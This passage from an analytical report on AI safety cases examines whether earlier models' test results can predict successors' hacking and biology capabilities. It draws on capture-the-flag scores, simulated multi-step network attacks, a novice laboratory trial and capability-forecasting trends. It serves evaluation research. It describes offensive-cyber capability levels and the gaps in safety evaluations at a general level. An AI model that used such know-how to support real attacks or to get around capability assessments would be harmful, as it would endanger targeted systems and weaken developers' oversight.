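Most of the evidence on reasoning training, longer thinking and distillation comes from mathematics, science questions and programming, but safety cases are about hacking and weapons. Hacking scores eventually jumped too, though the largest rises came later than in mathematics. If scores on dangerous tasks had kept to their old trends, a developer could still rely on a predecessor's results. The evidence on biology is less clear, because the best experiment with people found a much smaller benefit than the models' test scores suggest.

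### Hacking scores after the first reasoning models

GPT-4o did poorly on the 172 capture-the-flag hacking tasks described in OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024). With standard hacking tools and ten attempts per task, it solved 19% of the high-school tasks, none of the college-level ones and 1% of the professional ones. It often started sensibly, then failed to change strategy when its first approach didn't work, or filled its context window by printing large files.

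o1 beat GPT-4o by 65 percentage points on AIME, but its early hacking results were much less impressive. NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model* summarises joint tests from late 2024 by the American and British AI safety institutes (the British one is now AISI). They compared o1 with GPT-4o, o1-preview and two versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. On 40 public challenges, o1 solved 45% and the best of the other models 35%, or 18 challenges against 14. o1 solved everything that any of the others had solved, plus three cryptography challenges that had defeated them all. On the British institute's own set, o1 did worse than the best of the others, solving 36% of the apprentice-level tasks against 46%.

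The rise from 35% to 45% is 0.42 in log-odds, compared with 3.3 for o1's rise on AIME. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because one of the other models in the hacking test was o1-preview, which already had reasoning training. *Cybench* (2024), a public set of hacking challenges, allows a more direct comparison. With partial credit for unfinished tasks, o1-preview scored a total of 18.79 points and GPT-4o scored 11.75. But Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an ordinary chat model, scored 17.79, so reasoning training had not yet put o1-preview far ahead of the best model without it.

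o1 improved most on cryptography challenges, perhaps because cryptography is the part of hacking closest to mathematics. Other challenges need many rounds of tool use, and the version of o1 that the institutes tested had trouble calling tools and formatting its output. The institutes adapted their software to help it recover from errors, and warned that a version better suited to tools might score higher. Further training could fix this weakness, as it could DeepSeek-R1-Zero's poor instruction-following.

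By 2025, models were doing much better. Reworr, Petrov and Volkov (2025) report in *GPT-5 at CTFs* that GPT-5 came 25th in one of the year's hardest live hacking contests, ahead of 93% of the human competition. They compare this to the gold-medal results of AI models at the mathematics olympiad. One placing is a rough measure of skill, since the world's third-ranked team came only 24th in the same contest. There is also no earlier model's result to compare it with, so it is evidence of high ability but not of a jump.

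The clearest jump is in Irregular's *Frontier Model Performance on Offensive-Security Tasks*. Irregular keeps its tasks private so that models cannot learn the answers in training. Over 18 months, success on its easy and medium tasks rose steadily. On the hard tasks, which need expert-level skill, models scored near zero until mid-2025, then reached roughly 60% by late autumn.

A curve fitted to the hard-task results in mid-2025 would have been flat and close to zero. If "near zero" means 2%, the rise to 60% is an increase of 4.3 in log-odds, about five times the unexplained gain that crossed the danger threshold in the worked example. The easier tasks gave some warning, which supports Clymer and colleagues' advice to require a model to fail much easier versions of a dangerous task.

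Irregular attributes the rise to a combination of better reasoning, better training data and better scaffolding. Its figures average over the strongest models at each date, with different scaffolding at different times, so they don't show how much reasoning training contributed. Still, the large jump in mathematics came in September 2024, about a year before the one on hard hacking tasks. A developer who concluded from o1's hacking scores that reasoning training mattered little for cyber risk would have been wrong within about a year.

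### A simulated attack on a company network

Capture-the-flag tasks test one skill at a time, whereas a real attack takes many steps across several machines. AISI therefore built "cyber ranges", networks of computers used as practice targets. Its paper *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* tested seven models from August 2024 to February 2026 on two ranges. One simulates a 32-step attack on a corporate network and the other a 7-step attack on an industrial control system.

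With the same number of tokens, each generation of models got further than the one before. At 10 million tokens on the corporate network, the average rose from 1.7 steps for GPT-4o to 9.8 for Claude Opus 4.6. Increasing the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%, with no sign of a plateau. AISI points out that users need no particular technical skill to increase the budget.

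Over these 18 months, newer models increased the number of steps more than larger token budgets did. Switching from GPT-4o to Opus 4.6 multiplied it by 5.8, while using ten times as many tokens multiplied it by at most 1.6. A user who does both gets both gains. AISI later reported that Opus 4.6 averaged 16 steps at the larger budget, more than nine times GPT-4o's average at the smaller one. AISI tested GPT-4o only up to 10 million tokens, so it is uncertain how much of that difference is due to the budget.

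The number of steps completed overstates how close the models came to finishing the attack, because the remaining steps were longer. In the best single run, the model finished 22 of the 32 steps (69%), but AISI estimated that those steps would take a human expert only about 6 of the 14 hours needed for the whole attack. AISI has since raised its estimate for the whole attack to 20 hours, the figure it uses for the 2026 completions. The 6 hours come from the earlier estimate, so they can't be compared with the new total.

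On the industrial range, the latest models averaged 1.2 to 1.4 of the 7 steps and never got past the third. A developer could have used this result in February 2026 to argue that such attacks were beyond current models, but that argument would have held for only a few months.

In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, it was the first model to complete the corporate attack, in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6, the next best model. On expert-level capture-the-flag tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025, it succeeded 73% of the time.

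Mythos Preview did not complete the industrial range at first. AISI cautioned that this did not necessarily show weakness at attacking industrial equipment, because the model had got stuck on the range's ordinary computers. A low score on a long task may result from one early obstacle, and a small improvement can then reveal abilities that the test had not measured.

AISI then tested a newer checkpoint, a version of the same model saved later in its development. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that this checkpoint completed the corporate attack in 6 of 10 attempts and the industrial one in 3 of 10. No model had completed the industrial attack before. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed the corporate attack in 3 of 10 attempts.

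The rise from 3 to 6 completions could be luck. If both versions were equally good, a difference at least that large in favour of the newer one would occur about 18% of the time. The industrial completions are harder to attribute to luck. AISI concludes that notable jumps in capability do not always require a new model release. A safety case based on one checkpoint may therefore become outdated while the model keeps the same name.

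These ranges are easier than most real targets. The attacker starts with access to a small network that has no active defenders, and setting off alerts carries no penalty. AISI says it cannot tell whether Mythos Preview could attack a well-defended system.

Performance is lower in some harder environments. *AgentCyberRange* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) tested six AI systems on flaws in 15 real web applications and on eight simulated company networks, some with decoys and defences. The best system, which used GPT-5.5, solved 16.1% of the web tasks and 31.7% of the network tasks. More specific hints raised these figures to 33.0% and 46.3%. The systems often failed on long chains of steps, performed inconsistently between runs and triggered decoys.

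These results could support a claim that GPT-5.5 could not yet carry out attacks reliably by itself, but they only weakly support a claim that it could not cause harm. An attacker may need only one success, and a skilled attacker could supply the hints.

### Would earlier models have predicted the later ones?

AISI's published trend estimates for cyber tasks can be checked against the models that followed. In November 2025, AISI estimated that time horizons were doubling every 8 months. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025), published the following month, called this an upper bound on the doubling time. By February 2026, the estimate was 4.7 months, for an 80% success rate and a budget of 2.5 million tokens. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded both trends.

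The difference between the two estimates matters even over six months. AISI puts the horizon of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, at 16 minutes. A model released six months later would have a horizon of 27 minutes on the slower trend and 39 minutes on the faster one. Mythos Preview, announced about six months after Sonnet 4.5, succeeded on every attempt at AISI's six longest tasks, each of which should take a person at least 8 hours.

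Sonnet 4.5 may not have been the best starting point, since other models could have been stronger at hacking. But the faster trend would reach 8 hours in six months only if the starting horizon were about 3.3 hours. In mid-2025, AISI put the horizon for even a 50% success rate at just over an hour.

AISI's February estimate of the doubling time stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any one model was left out, which gave AISI good reason to think the estimate was stable. This check measures how much the trend depends on individual past models. It can't establish that later models will follow the trend, and the next two models departed from it.

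The size of the overshoot is uncertain. The longest task in the suite takes 12 hours, only six take 8 hours or more, and AISI has few human completion times for those six. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 solved nearly all of them, so the suite can no longer measure their horizons properly. AISI does not know whether the two models are an isolated break or the start of a faster trend.

This is not a direct refutation of premise 2, because AISI's curve relates capability to release date, whereas premise 2 relates it to pretraining compute. If Anthropic used much more pretraining compute for Mythos Preview than for its earlier models, a compute curve might have predicted the result. Outsiders cannot check this because Anthropic has not published how much compute it used.

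### From High to Critical in seven months

OpenAI's classifications show how quickly an inability argument about hacking can stop being valid. Its *Preparedness Framework* defines two danger levels. A model is High in cybersecurity if it removes existing bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for example by automating whole operations against reasonably well-protected targets. It is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened, critical systems without human help, or carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets given only a general goal.

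In April 2025, OpenAI judged o3 and o4-mini to be below its High threshold in cybersecurity, biology and AI self-improvement. That August, it publicly released the weights of gpt-oss-120b. To estimate what an attacker could do with them, OpenAI fine-tuned the model adversarially. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the fine-tuned model was comparable to o3 on hacking tasks and also below High.

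In November 2025, OpenAI placed GPT-5.1-Codex-Max below the High threshold but expected models to cross it "in the near future". It still placed the next coding model, GPT-5.2-Codex, below High in its *Addendum to GPT-5.2 System Card*. Its forecast proved right in February 2026, when it treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High. Trends can give a useful general warning even when they are too imprecise to show that a particular model is below the threshold.

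The move to High did not involve a large jump on the tests with published comparisons. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) reports that GPT-5.3-Codex matched GPT-5.2-Codex on professional capture-the-flag tasks and scored 90%, compared with its predecessor's 87%, on a test of flaws in web applications. OpenAI ran 34 of these web challenges three times each, so the difference is about 3 runs in 102 and could easily be chance.

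OpenAI reclassified GPT-5.3-Codex because it was the first model to pass the thresholds on all three of the company's cyber tests, including one on simulated networks. GPT-5.2-Codex had fallen short on consistency. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that GPT-5.3-Codex was High, but could no longer rule it out. This is a failure of premise 4 that doesn't require a surprising new method, because when a model is just below a threshold, even a small improvement can put its successor above it.

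A larger change came in August 2026, when OpenAI said that it could not rule out the Critical level for a model called Astra. It had assessed earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, as High. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) classified the model as Critical on 1 September, after the company's experts found that Astra could discover unknown flaws in a hardened browser and operating system and turn them into working attacks.

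Astra also scored 100% when OpenAI gave it a public test of exploiting known flaws. The answers might have leaked into its training data, so OpenAI built a second test from 20 serious flaws disclosed between June and August 2026. Astra again did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol and used far fewer tokens.

Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compares the same two models. Its FrontierCyber suite uses real software and devices with no planted flaws, and CyScenarioBench tests long, multi-stage attacks. The last row shows the one group of Irregular's shorter tasks on which Astra barely improved.

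| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | Gain in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierCyber, Easy | 14% | 63% | 2.35 |
| FrontierCyber, Medium | 15% | 30% | 0.89 |
| FrontierCyber, Hard | 17% | 39% | 1.14 |
| FrontierCyber, Elite | 0% | 0% | None |
| CyScenarioBench | 27% | 59% | 1.36 |
| Evasion tasks | 51% | 52% | 0.04 |

Four of the six gains exceed the 0.87 from the worked example, while the gain in evasion is close to zero. No single correction would therefore fit all six, as was also the case with DeepSeek-R1-Zero.

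GPT-5.6 Sol also did slightly better on the Hard tasks than on the Easy ones, so testing it only on the easiest attacks, as Goemans and colleagues' template allows, would have poorly predicted its performance on harder ones.

Irregular concludes that the capabilities it observed in Astra did not extend to successful attacks on fully hardened targets, but OpenAI reports working attacks on a hardened browser and operating system. They may have meant different things by "hardened", and they used different tests. For example, Irregular's testers had switched off a protective layer for the browser exploit, whereas OpenAI reports an attack that got past it. A developer who had seen only Irregular's results would have had a stronger case that Astra was below Critical.

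### Biology scores and precautionary classifications

Biology scores rose earlier and more gradually than cyber scores. AISI asks models open-ended questions on which people with relevant PhDs score about 38%. In 2022, models scored about 40% below that baseline, or roughly 23%. They passed the experts in early 2024 and were 60% above them by 2025, or roughly 61%. On questions about what has gone wrong in an experiment, the best models scored almost 90% higher than experts, who averaged 44%.

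Models passed AISI's first expert baseline before OpenAI announced o1, so reasoning training can't explain that part of the rise. In the joint tests of o1, the American institute found that o1 scored about as well as the best earlier models on multiple-choice biology questions. Giving o1 specialised software helped more, particularly with DNA and protein sequences.

Later models gained skills closer to practical work. According to AISI, models first wrote feasible laboratory protocols in late 2024 and first beat experts at troubleshooting from photographs in mid-2025. AISI also asked people without relevant expertise to write a protocol for recovering a virus. Their odds of producing a feasible one were 4.7 times as high with a model as with the internet alone (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9).

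OpenAI placed o3 below High in biology in April 2025 but treated the GPT-5 series as High. It also treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High in February 2026, although the model's scores were mixed. GPT-5.3-Codex scored above the median expert's 22.1% on virology troubleshooting questions but below the median expert's 42% on open-ended questions about published protocols. On several of the tests it performed much like the previous model.

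Here OpenAI used a predecessor's classification to justify more caution. If GPT-5.3-Codex is less dangerous than its predecessors, the company has imposed some unnecessary safeguards. If OpenAI instead used a predecessor's classification to justify omitting safeguards and was wrong, it would deploy a dangerous model without them. The same evidence can therefore be strong enough to justify keeping safeguards but too weak to justify removing them.

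The card also reports that GPT-5.2-Thinking appeared to do worse than other models on one biology test because it refused to answer, or gave only a limited safe answer, 30% of the time. OpenAI counts such responses as successes when it decides whether a model has crossed a threshold. Otherwise, a model that could help but refused would look incapable, and someone who later removed its restrictions would have access to the ability.

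### A laboratory trial with novices

Good written answers may not be enough for someone who has never worked in a laboratory to do the work there. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, the largest public trial of its kind. They randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use the internet either with leading AI models (77 people) or without any (76 people). Participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks to attempt five tasks that together resemble the work of making a virus from a known genetic sequence.

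The conditions were meant to resemble those of a novice working alone. Participants had a fully equipped laboratory but no instructions, and had to choose their materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The AI companies' safety classifiers, which block dangerous answers, were off. Hong and colleagues registered the main measure in advance, and the people who judged success did not know which group a participant was in.

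Four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) completed the three core tasks, so that measure showed no sign of a benefit. The AI group had higher success rates on four of the five individual tasks, but none of the differences was statistically significant across all participants. The difference closest to significance was in growing cells, where 68.8% of the AI group succeeded compared with 55.3% of the internet group. It was significant among people who attended at least 35 sessions (79.7% against 62.5%).

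The trial was so small that it could easily have missed a true doubling of the completion rate, its main measure. With five completions in the internet group, the AI group would have needed 13, about 2.6 times the internet group's rate, for the difference to be significant at the usual 5% level.

To address this weakness, Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks in a statistical model they chose after the trial. They estimated a 1.4-fold increase in success on a typical task, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The interval is compatible with no benefit, and this analysis deserves less weight than the registered one. The AI group also did better on a finer measure of progress, with a higher completion rate at 21 of 22 intermediate steps.

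The participants' experience helps explain why their results were so modest despite the models' high benchmark scores. The models gave useful step-by-step instructions for growing cells, but often supplied wrong genetic sequences and materials for another task. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. Over the eight weeks, the AI group came to think the models had helped them less, while the other group increasingly believed the models would have helped.

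AISI reports more worrying results from its own unpublished studies, saying that novices can succeed at hard laboratory tasks with a model's help and that those who used the model more were more likely to succeed. Hong and colleagues found no significant link between model use and success in the cell task. Because the details of AISI's studies are not available, Hong and colleagues' trial is the stronger evidence, although it too was small.

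The trial gives good reason to doubt that a high score on a biology test means large uplift for novices. But a developer making an inability argument has to show that any uplift is acceptably small, and the pooled estimate does not rule out a model more than doubling a novice's chance of success. The trial also studied people with little experience, so it is weak evidence about what a trained biologist could do with a model's help.

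The trial ended in August 2025, so applying its result to 2026 models would itself be a predecessor argument. Better tools or further training might correct some of the errors that held participants back, such as wrong sequences. The manual skills may be slower to change, but only another trial could establish that.

### Which gains can outsiders attribute to post-training?

An outsider can attribute a jump to post-training only if they know that pretraining compute stayed about the same. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's gains in mathematics can be clearly attributed to post-training because DeepSeek published the base model and trained other models from it. Companies have not disclosed pretraining compute for the closed models of 2026, so a large jump between two of them could come from reasoning training, distillation, better data or a much larger pretraining run.

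| Comparison | Gain | What may have changed |
|---|---|---|
| One model on AISI's range, 10 million or 100 million tokens | Up to 59% more steps | Token budget |
| One model with AISI's old or improved scaffolding | About 10 percentage points | Software around the model |
| GPT-4o to o1 | Small, mainly in cryptography | Reasoning training and perhaps the base model |
| Two checkpoints of Mythos Preview | 3 to 6 completions in 10 | Further training of an unknown kind |
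| Irregular's hard tasks in 2025 | Near zero to about 60% | Models, training data and scaffolding |
| GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra | 34 to 86 of 226 FrontierCyber tasks | Anything, including pretraining compute |

Only the first two rows are clean comparisons, because the model is the same within each and pretraining compute therefore cannot explain the gain. Both are direct evidence against premise 5, which holds only if people use a model as the testers did. In the scaffolding experiment, AISI improved the instructions and tools around a leading model. The improved version also needed only about 13% as many tokens as an unimproved one to reach a 25% success rate.

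The comparison of o1 with GPT-4o nearly isolates the effect of reasoning training, if OpenAI built both on the same base model, but the gain in hacking was small. The two Mythos Preview checkpoints are promising evidence for the effect of later training, and would be much stronger evidence if Anthropic disclosed what it did between them. Irregular's hard tasks and the comparison of Astra with Sol have the most alarming numbers, but the evidence for what caused those numbers is the weakest.

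OpenAI's *GPT-4.5 System Card* (2025) says that the company scaled up pretraining beyond GPT-4o and found no significant increase in safety risk over existing models. Those models already included o1, so GPT-4.5 could have been more dangerous than GPT-4o without exceeding the most dangerous model available. The finding is therefore consistent with the idea that reasoning training, not pretraining, drove the later rise in risk, but does not establish it.

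Researchers could get better evidence from models with public weights, the best of which AISI found to be only months behind the frontier in hacking. If a developer also publishes the base model, researchers could give copies of it different amounts of reasoning training and run the same hacking tests on each. The results would show how reasoning training affects hacking ability, as DeepSeek's experiments did for mathematics.

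A developer knows how much pretraining compute each of its own models used, so it does not have this difficulty. If Astra's pretraining run was many times larger than Sol's, premise 3 was false and a rule based on compute would have required a new assessment. If the two runs were about the same size, premise 2 was false and the rule might have missed the change. OpenAI tested Astra directly, so its classification did not depend on knowing which premise was false.

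Public results show how quickly the change happened, whatever its cause. No model had completed AISI's corporate attack by February 2026, but one did in April. A developer relying on six-month-old results that April, as Anthropic's 2024 policy could allow, would have been using evidence from before the change.

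## Whether other trends can predict the next model

A developer could accept all of this evidence and still keep the predecessor argument by choosing a better predictor than pretraining compute. A model that jumps above the trend for pretraining compute may still fall on the trend for another variable. For example, the developer could rewrite premise 2 to claim that one curve links a model's release date to its capability, and the other premises would need little change.

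The best defence of an inability argument is that other trends can predict the next model, because progress since 2024 has been surprisingly regular on some measures. To use this defence, a developer needs a forecast whose error is smaller than the margin below the danger threshold. The forecast also has to cover the dangerous skill itself, since a model can be unremarkable overall but excellent at hacking.

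### A general score plotted against time

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines results from many benchmarks into one score, so that Epoch AI can compare models that took different tests. Epoch AI explains the kind of statistics involved in Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), where it builds a similar index for mathematics. The probability that model *i* answers question *j* correctly is

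1 / (1 + exp(−*a*ⱼ(*θ*ᵢ − *b*ⱼ)))

where *θ*ᵢ is the model's ability, *b*ⱼ is the question's difficulty and *a*ⱼ measures how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. A computer estimates all of these together. The scale puts Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

Since September 2024, the best score has risen in a nearly straight line, by 14 points a year. Epoch AI fitted that line to reasoning models released up to June 2026. Extending it to early September gives a score of 165.3, with a 90% prediction band from 162.0 to 170.8. GPT-6 Astra then scored 166, very close to the forecast, which used no information about how OpenAI had trained the model.

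The same method would have failed for o1, which scored 143 on the index. A straight line through the scores of the five models that set records between March 2023 and June 2024 gives 130 for December 2024, when OpenAI released the full version of o1, or 136 without GPT-4, the oldest of the five. Even Epoch AI's trend for models without reasoning training, which it fitted afterwards to releases up to February 2025, gives only 134 for that month, with a band from 129 to 139. o1 reached its score about 16 months earlier than that trend would have.

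The forecast band is wide even when the trend holds. The band for September 2026 spans 8.8 points, or between seven and eight months of progress at the current rate. A developer whose model is within 8.8 points of a danger threshold could not use the forecast to show that its next model will stay below the threshold.

A correct forecast of the average can also miss an important change in one capability. Astra scored only four points higher than GPT-5.6 Sol on the index, but the two models were far apart on most of Irregular's hacking tests, and OpenAI classified only Astra as Critical in cybersecurity. Astra's scores also differ by subject. Epoch AI gives it a record 170 in mathematics but 164 in software engineering, where Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 has 167.

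### Time horizons

METR's time horizons are based on tasks closer to those in a safety case, because METR tests models as agents, mostly on software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR estimates each model's 50% horizon by fitting a curve to the model's successes and failures.

By this measure, o1 was roughly on trend. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had a horizon of 19 minutes in June 2024. At the threefold yearly growth that the post *METR Time Horizons* gives for the years before 2024, the forecast for o1 is 32 minutes. METR measured 39 minutes, with an interval from 18 to 84. o1 probably stayed near the trend because its largest gains were in mathematics, while early versions struggled to use tools. A developer using this predictor in 2024 would have been right about o1, but to choose it, they would have needed to know that agent tasks would stay on trend when general scores did not.

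Forecasts for later models depend heavily on the starting year and the set of tasks. In METR (2026), a release note for its expanded suite, the organisation reports these doubling times:

| Models released from | Doubling time, old tasks | Doubling time, new tasks | Growth in six months, new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 196 days | 1.9× |
| 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 2.6× |
| 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 4.1× |

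The first row for the new tasks still uses old estimates for the earliest models. The new tasks and testing software also changed individual models' results. GPT-5's horizon rose by 55%, from 138 to 214 minutes, while the horizons of two GPT-4 versions fell by 35% and 57%.

Claude Opus 4.6 is one test of these trends. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 320 minutes in November 2025, and Opus 4.6 followed 73 days later. The doubling times in the table give forecasts of 6.9 to 9.4 hours for Opus 4.6. METR's first estimate, as reported by the news site AIgazine, was higher, at about 14.5 hours. But its 95% interval ran from 6 to nearly 98 hours, which is too wide to confirm or refute the trends. METR also corrected a mistake in its calculations the following month.

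Longer horizons are even harder to check. The new suite has 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and METR has measured human times for only 5 of them. When METR added Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with these tasks. *METR Time Horizons* had predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizeable share of compute. METR's tasks may now be too short to show whether growth slows. AISI's cyber horizons have a similar limit, and the newest models have exceeded AISI's published trends.

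A time horizon also averages over very different tasks. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that GPT-5, which has a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded on around a third of the tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and 3 hours, always failed on around a third and had mixed results on the rest. Even with a perfect forecast of the horizon, a developer would be unsure which group a particular attack belongs to.

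### Predicting agents from cheaper tests

A developer can also predict a new model's performance on a dangerous task from its scores on ordinary benchmarks. The usual method is an observational scaling law, which researchers fit to existing models from many developers instead of training a new series of models. They reduce each model's benchmark results to one or a few ability scores, then fit a curve that relates those scores to success on the dangerous task. The developer then runs the ordinary benchmarks on the new model and uses the curve to predict its success.

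Predicting a dangerous skill from a new model's scores on easy-to-run tests avoids the main weakness of predicting it from pretraining compute. Those scores already include whatever reasoning training or distillation has added to the model's general ability. The method assumes only that the relationship between general ability and the dangerous skill stays the same.

Other trends did not predict o1's time horizon. A line relating ECI scores to the logarithm of time horizon, fitted to six leading OpenAI and Anthropic models released before o1, predicts about three hours for o1. The measured horizon was 39 minutes, less than a quarter of that. This error would have made a developer too cautious, but a later forecast could have made the developer not cautious enough. A line through the first three reasoning models that METR measured (o1-preview, o1 and DeepSeek-R1) predicts 68 minutes for GPT-5,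 half of the 137 minutes that METR first measured. Three models are a poor basis for a forecast, but a developer in early 2025 had few others to use.

A forecast from February 2026 was sensitive to a single benchmark. The forecaster predicted the horizons of Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex from eight models that METR had already tested. The forecast put Opus 4.6 far ahead, largely because of its high score on a set of abstract puzzles. Within about two weeks, Google published results for a new Gemini model, which changed the estimated difficulty of those puzzles. The revised forecast put GPT-5.3-Codex slightly ahead, although neither it nor Opus 4.6 had changed. The forecaster also suspected that companies publish the benchmarks on which their models do best.

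A method can have a small average error and still fail badly on one task. In *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026) studied the related problem of predicting a model's accuracy on 66 separate tasks. Standard S-shaped curves were off by 3.56% on average, and a neural network that also used the model's earlier accuracy reduced this to 1.99%. But a method that was off by 1 point on 65 tasks and by 66 points on the last would also average about 2 points of error. The paper also found that as models scale, accuracy improves steadily on some tasks, levels off on others and gets worse on some.

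AISI found that newer models do worse than their predecessors on roughly 10–30% of tasks. If progress is that uneven, a model can also gain far more on one task than it does on average. If success on one of 40 tests went from 5% to 60% and the others stayed the same, the plain average would rise by only 1.4 points.

### Reinforcement-learning compute

If reinforcement learning caused the jumps, the natural repair is to plot capability against the compute spent on it. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, used more than 400,000 GPU-hours to study whether such curves can predict a long training run from its early part. For a fixed model and set of training problems, they fit

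*R*(*C*) = *R*₀ + (*A* − *R*₀) / (1 + (*C*_mid / *C*)^*B*)

where *R* is the success rate after an amount *C* of reinforcement learning, *R*₀ is the starting rate and *A* is the ceiling. *C*_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of the possible gain, and *B* controls how steeply the curve rises.

Khatri and colleagues fitted a curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of training for a model with 8 billion weights, then continued training to 100,000. The later results closely followed the curve. For a larger model, a curve fitted to the first 16,000 hours stayed accurate up to 45,000. These forecasts cover two- to threefold increases in compute, whereas the paper reports that OpenAI used more than ten times as much reinforcement-learning compute for o3 as for o1. The forecasts were also tested on 1,000 mathematics problems from the same collection as the training problems, and scores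 on such problems are much easier to predict than performance on an unfamiliar kind of task.

The ceiling depends on details of the training method. Using more precise arithmetic in the model's final layer raised the ceiling from 52% to 61%. Suppose that a model starts at 20%, *C*_mid is 10,000 GPU-hours, *B* is 1 and a success rate of 50% is dangerous. After 100,000 GPU-hours, a model with the 52% ceiling reaches 49% and one with the 61% ceiling reaches 57%. If the developer made this change after training the predecessor, the predecessor's curve would therefore wrongly predict that the new model stays below the dangerous level.

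The method could not have predicted o1 from GPT-4o, because there was no earlier run of this kind to fit. Even now, a developer needs results from the new model's own training to fit the curve, and Khatri and colleagues usually leave out the first 1,500 GPU-hours because including them makes the fit less stable. The curve can help a developer decide when to pause a run for testing, but by then the evidence comes from the new model rather than its predecessor.

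Some information from one base model may carry over to the next. In the chess experiments in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, pretraining loss predicted scores after a lot of reinforcement learning better than it predicted scores before any. To rely on this, a developer would still have to keep the training method the same, and the result may not extend from chess puzzles to tasks as different as network attacks.

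Training results in one subject are a poor guide to other subjects. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained a Qwen model and a Gemma model with reinforcement learning on the same 48,000 mathematics problems. Both improved in mathematics, but their scores moved in opposite directions on many other tasks. On a puzzle called BoxNet, for example, the Qwen model's single-attempt success rate rose from 3.8% to 9.9%, while the Gemma model's fell. Cheng and colleagues also fitted scaling curves to their runs and found that the reliability of the forecasts depended on the training data and the subject of the test.

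*An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) tested longer forecasts in Craftax, a computer game that researchers use to train agents. Its fitted laws were accurate at 10 to 100 times the original compute, a much longer range than Khatri and colleagues tested. But the best achievable score did not follow a single law throughout training, and the paper argues against assuming that every training environment has one. An agent learning a game is very different from a language model learning to hack, so this finding is more a reason for caution than direct evidence about language models.

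### When a trend changes

All of these forecasts assume that the pattern in past data will continue. Epoch AI calls its own projection of the ECI a "naive forecast". The projection's prediction band accounts for errors in the scores, uncertainty about the slope and the scatter of models around the line, but not for a change in the slope over time.

Growth in the best ECI score sped up in 2024, but researchers established this only later. Using data up to December 2025, Epoch AI dated the change to 8 April 2024 and estimated that growth rose from about 8 to 15 points a year. The 90% interval for the date runs from March 2023 to August 2024, so it ends before OpenAI announced o1. The interval for the speed-up runs from 1.3 to 3.1 times. In March 2025, nearly a year after the estimated date, METR published a smooth trend for its own measure, with a single doubling time of about seven months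 from 2019 onwards.

Epoch AI later compared eight kinds of curve by hiding recent results and testing how well each curve predicted them. On three of four measures, separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models did best, but several curves with steadily accelerating growth did nearly as well. These curves diverge when extended, and Epoch could not tell from the data which was right. No one could have fitted a separate line for reasoning models before those models existed. The fourth measure, based on unusual machine-learning tasks with only five attempts and no outside tools, showed no acceleration, though it had only about a year of earlier data for comparison.

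Epoch AI's two ECI analyses together cover a little under five years and contain one clear break in the trend. If breaks continued at that rate, there would be about a 10% chance of one in any six months, twice the 5% chance that the band leaves for a score above its upper limit. One break is far too little data to estimate a rate, but leaving breaks out of a forecast amounts to giving them zero probability. There may already be signs of another break. According to Globaia, an online dashboard, METR estimated in November 2026 that the pace of progress at Anthropic had about doubled.

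o1 scored about 8 points above the trend for earlier models. A developer could allow for a similar surprise by adding 8 points, or seven months of progress at the current pace, to the forecast. The developer would then have to work out what those points mean for hacking or biology, and the index provides no way to do that.

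## What a sound inability claim now has to show

A trend that predicts average scores cannot show that the next model will be bad at hacking. A developer who still wants to use a predecessor's test results therefore needs evidence about how the new model was trained and how people will use it.

### The argument in claims and evidence

Take the developer in the worked example, whose predecessor model solved 20% of a set of hacking tasks, with 40% as the danger threshold. In the notation of claims, arguments and evidence, its case for the new model would look like this:

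- **Claim:** Until a stated date, the new model would score below 40% on these tasks, even without safeguards and with as many tokens as the attacker could afford.
- **Argument:** The predecessor's results can stand in for the same tests on the new model.
- **Evidence:** The predecessor's full results, the new model's score on a short automated test, and the training records of both models.

The argument is a substitution, and it now needs five side-claims:

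| Side-claim | Evidence for it | Defeater that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Both models had the same kind and amount of post-training | Training records, and a short test of the new model that matches the curve | A small change in method can have a large effect |
| The new model's score has stopped rising with the token budget | Scores at growing budgets, with both one long attempt and several shorter ones | Better scaffolding could make the score rise again |
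| The new model did not learn from a stronger teacher | A list of the models whose outputs are in the training data | Web pages may contain other models' answers |
| Testers drew out the best performance they could | Fine-tuning on similar tasks, transcripts of failures, outside review | Attackers may have better training examples |
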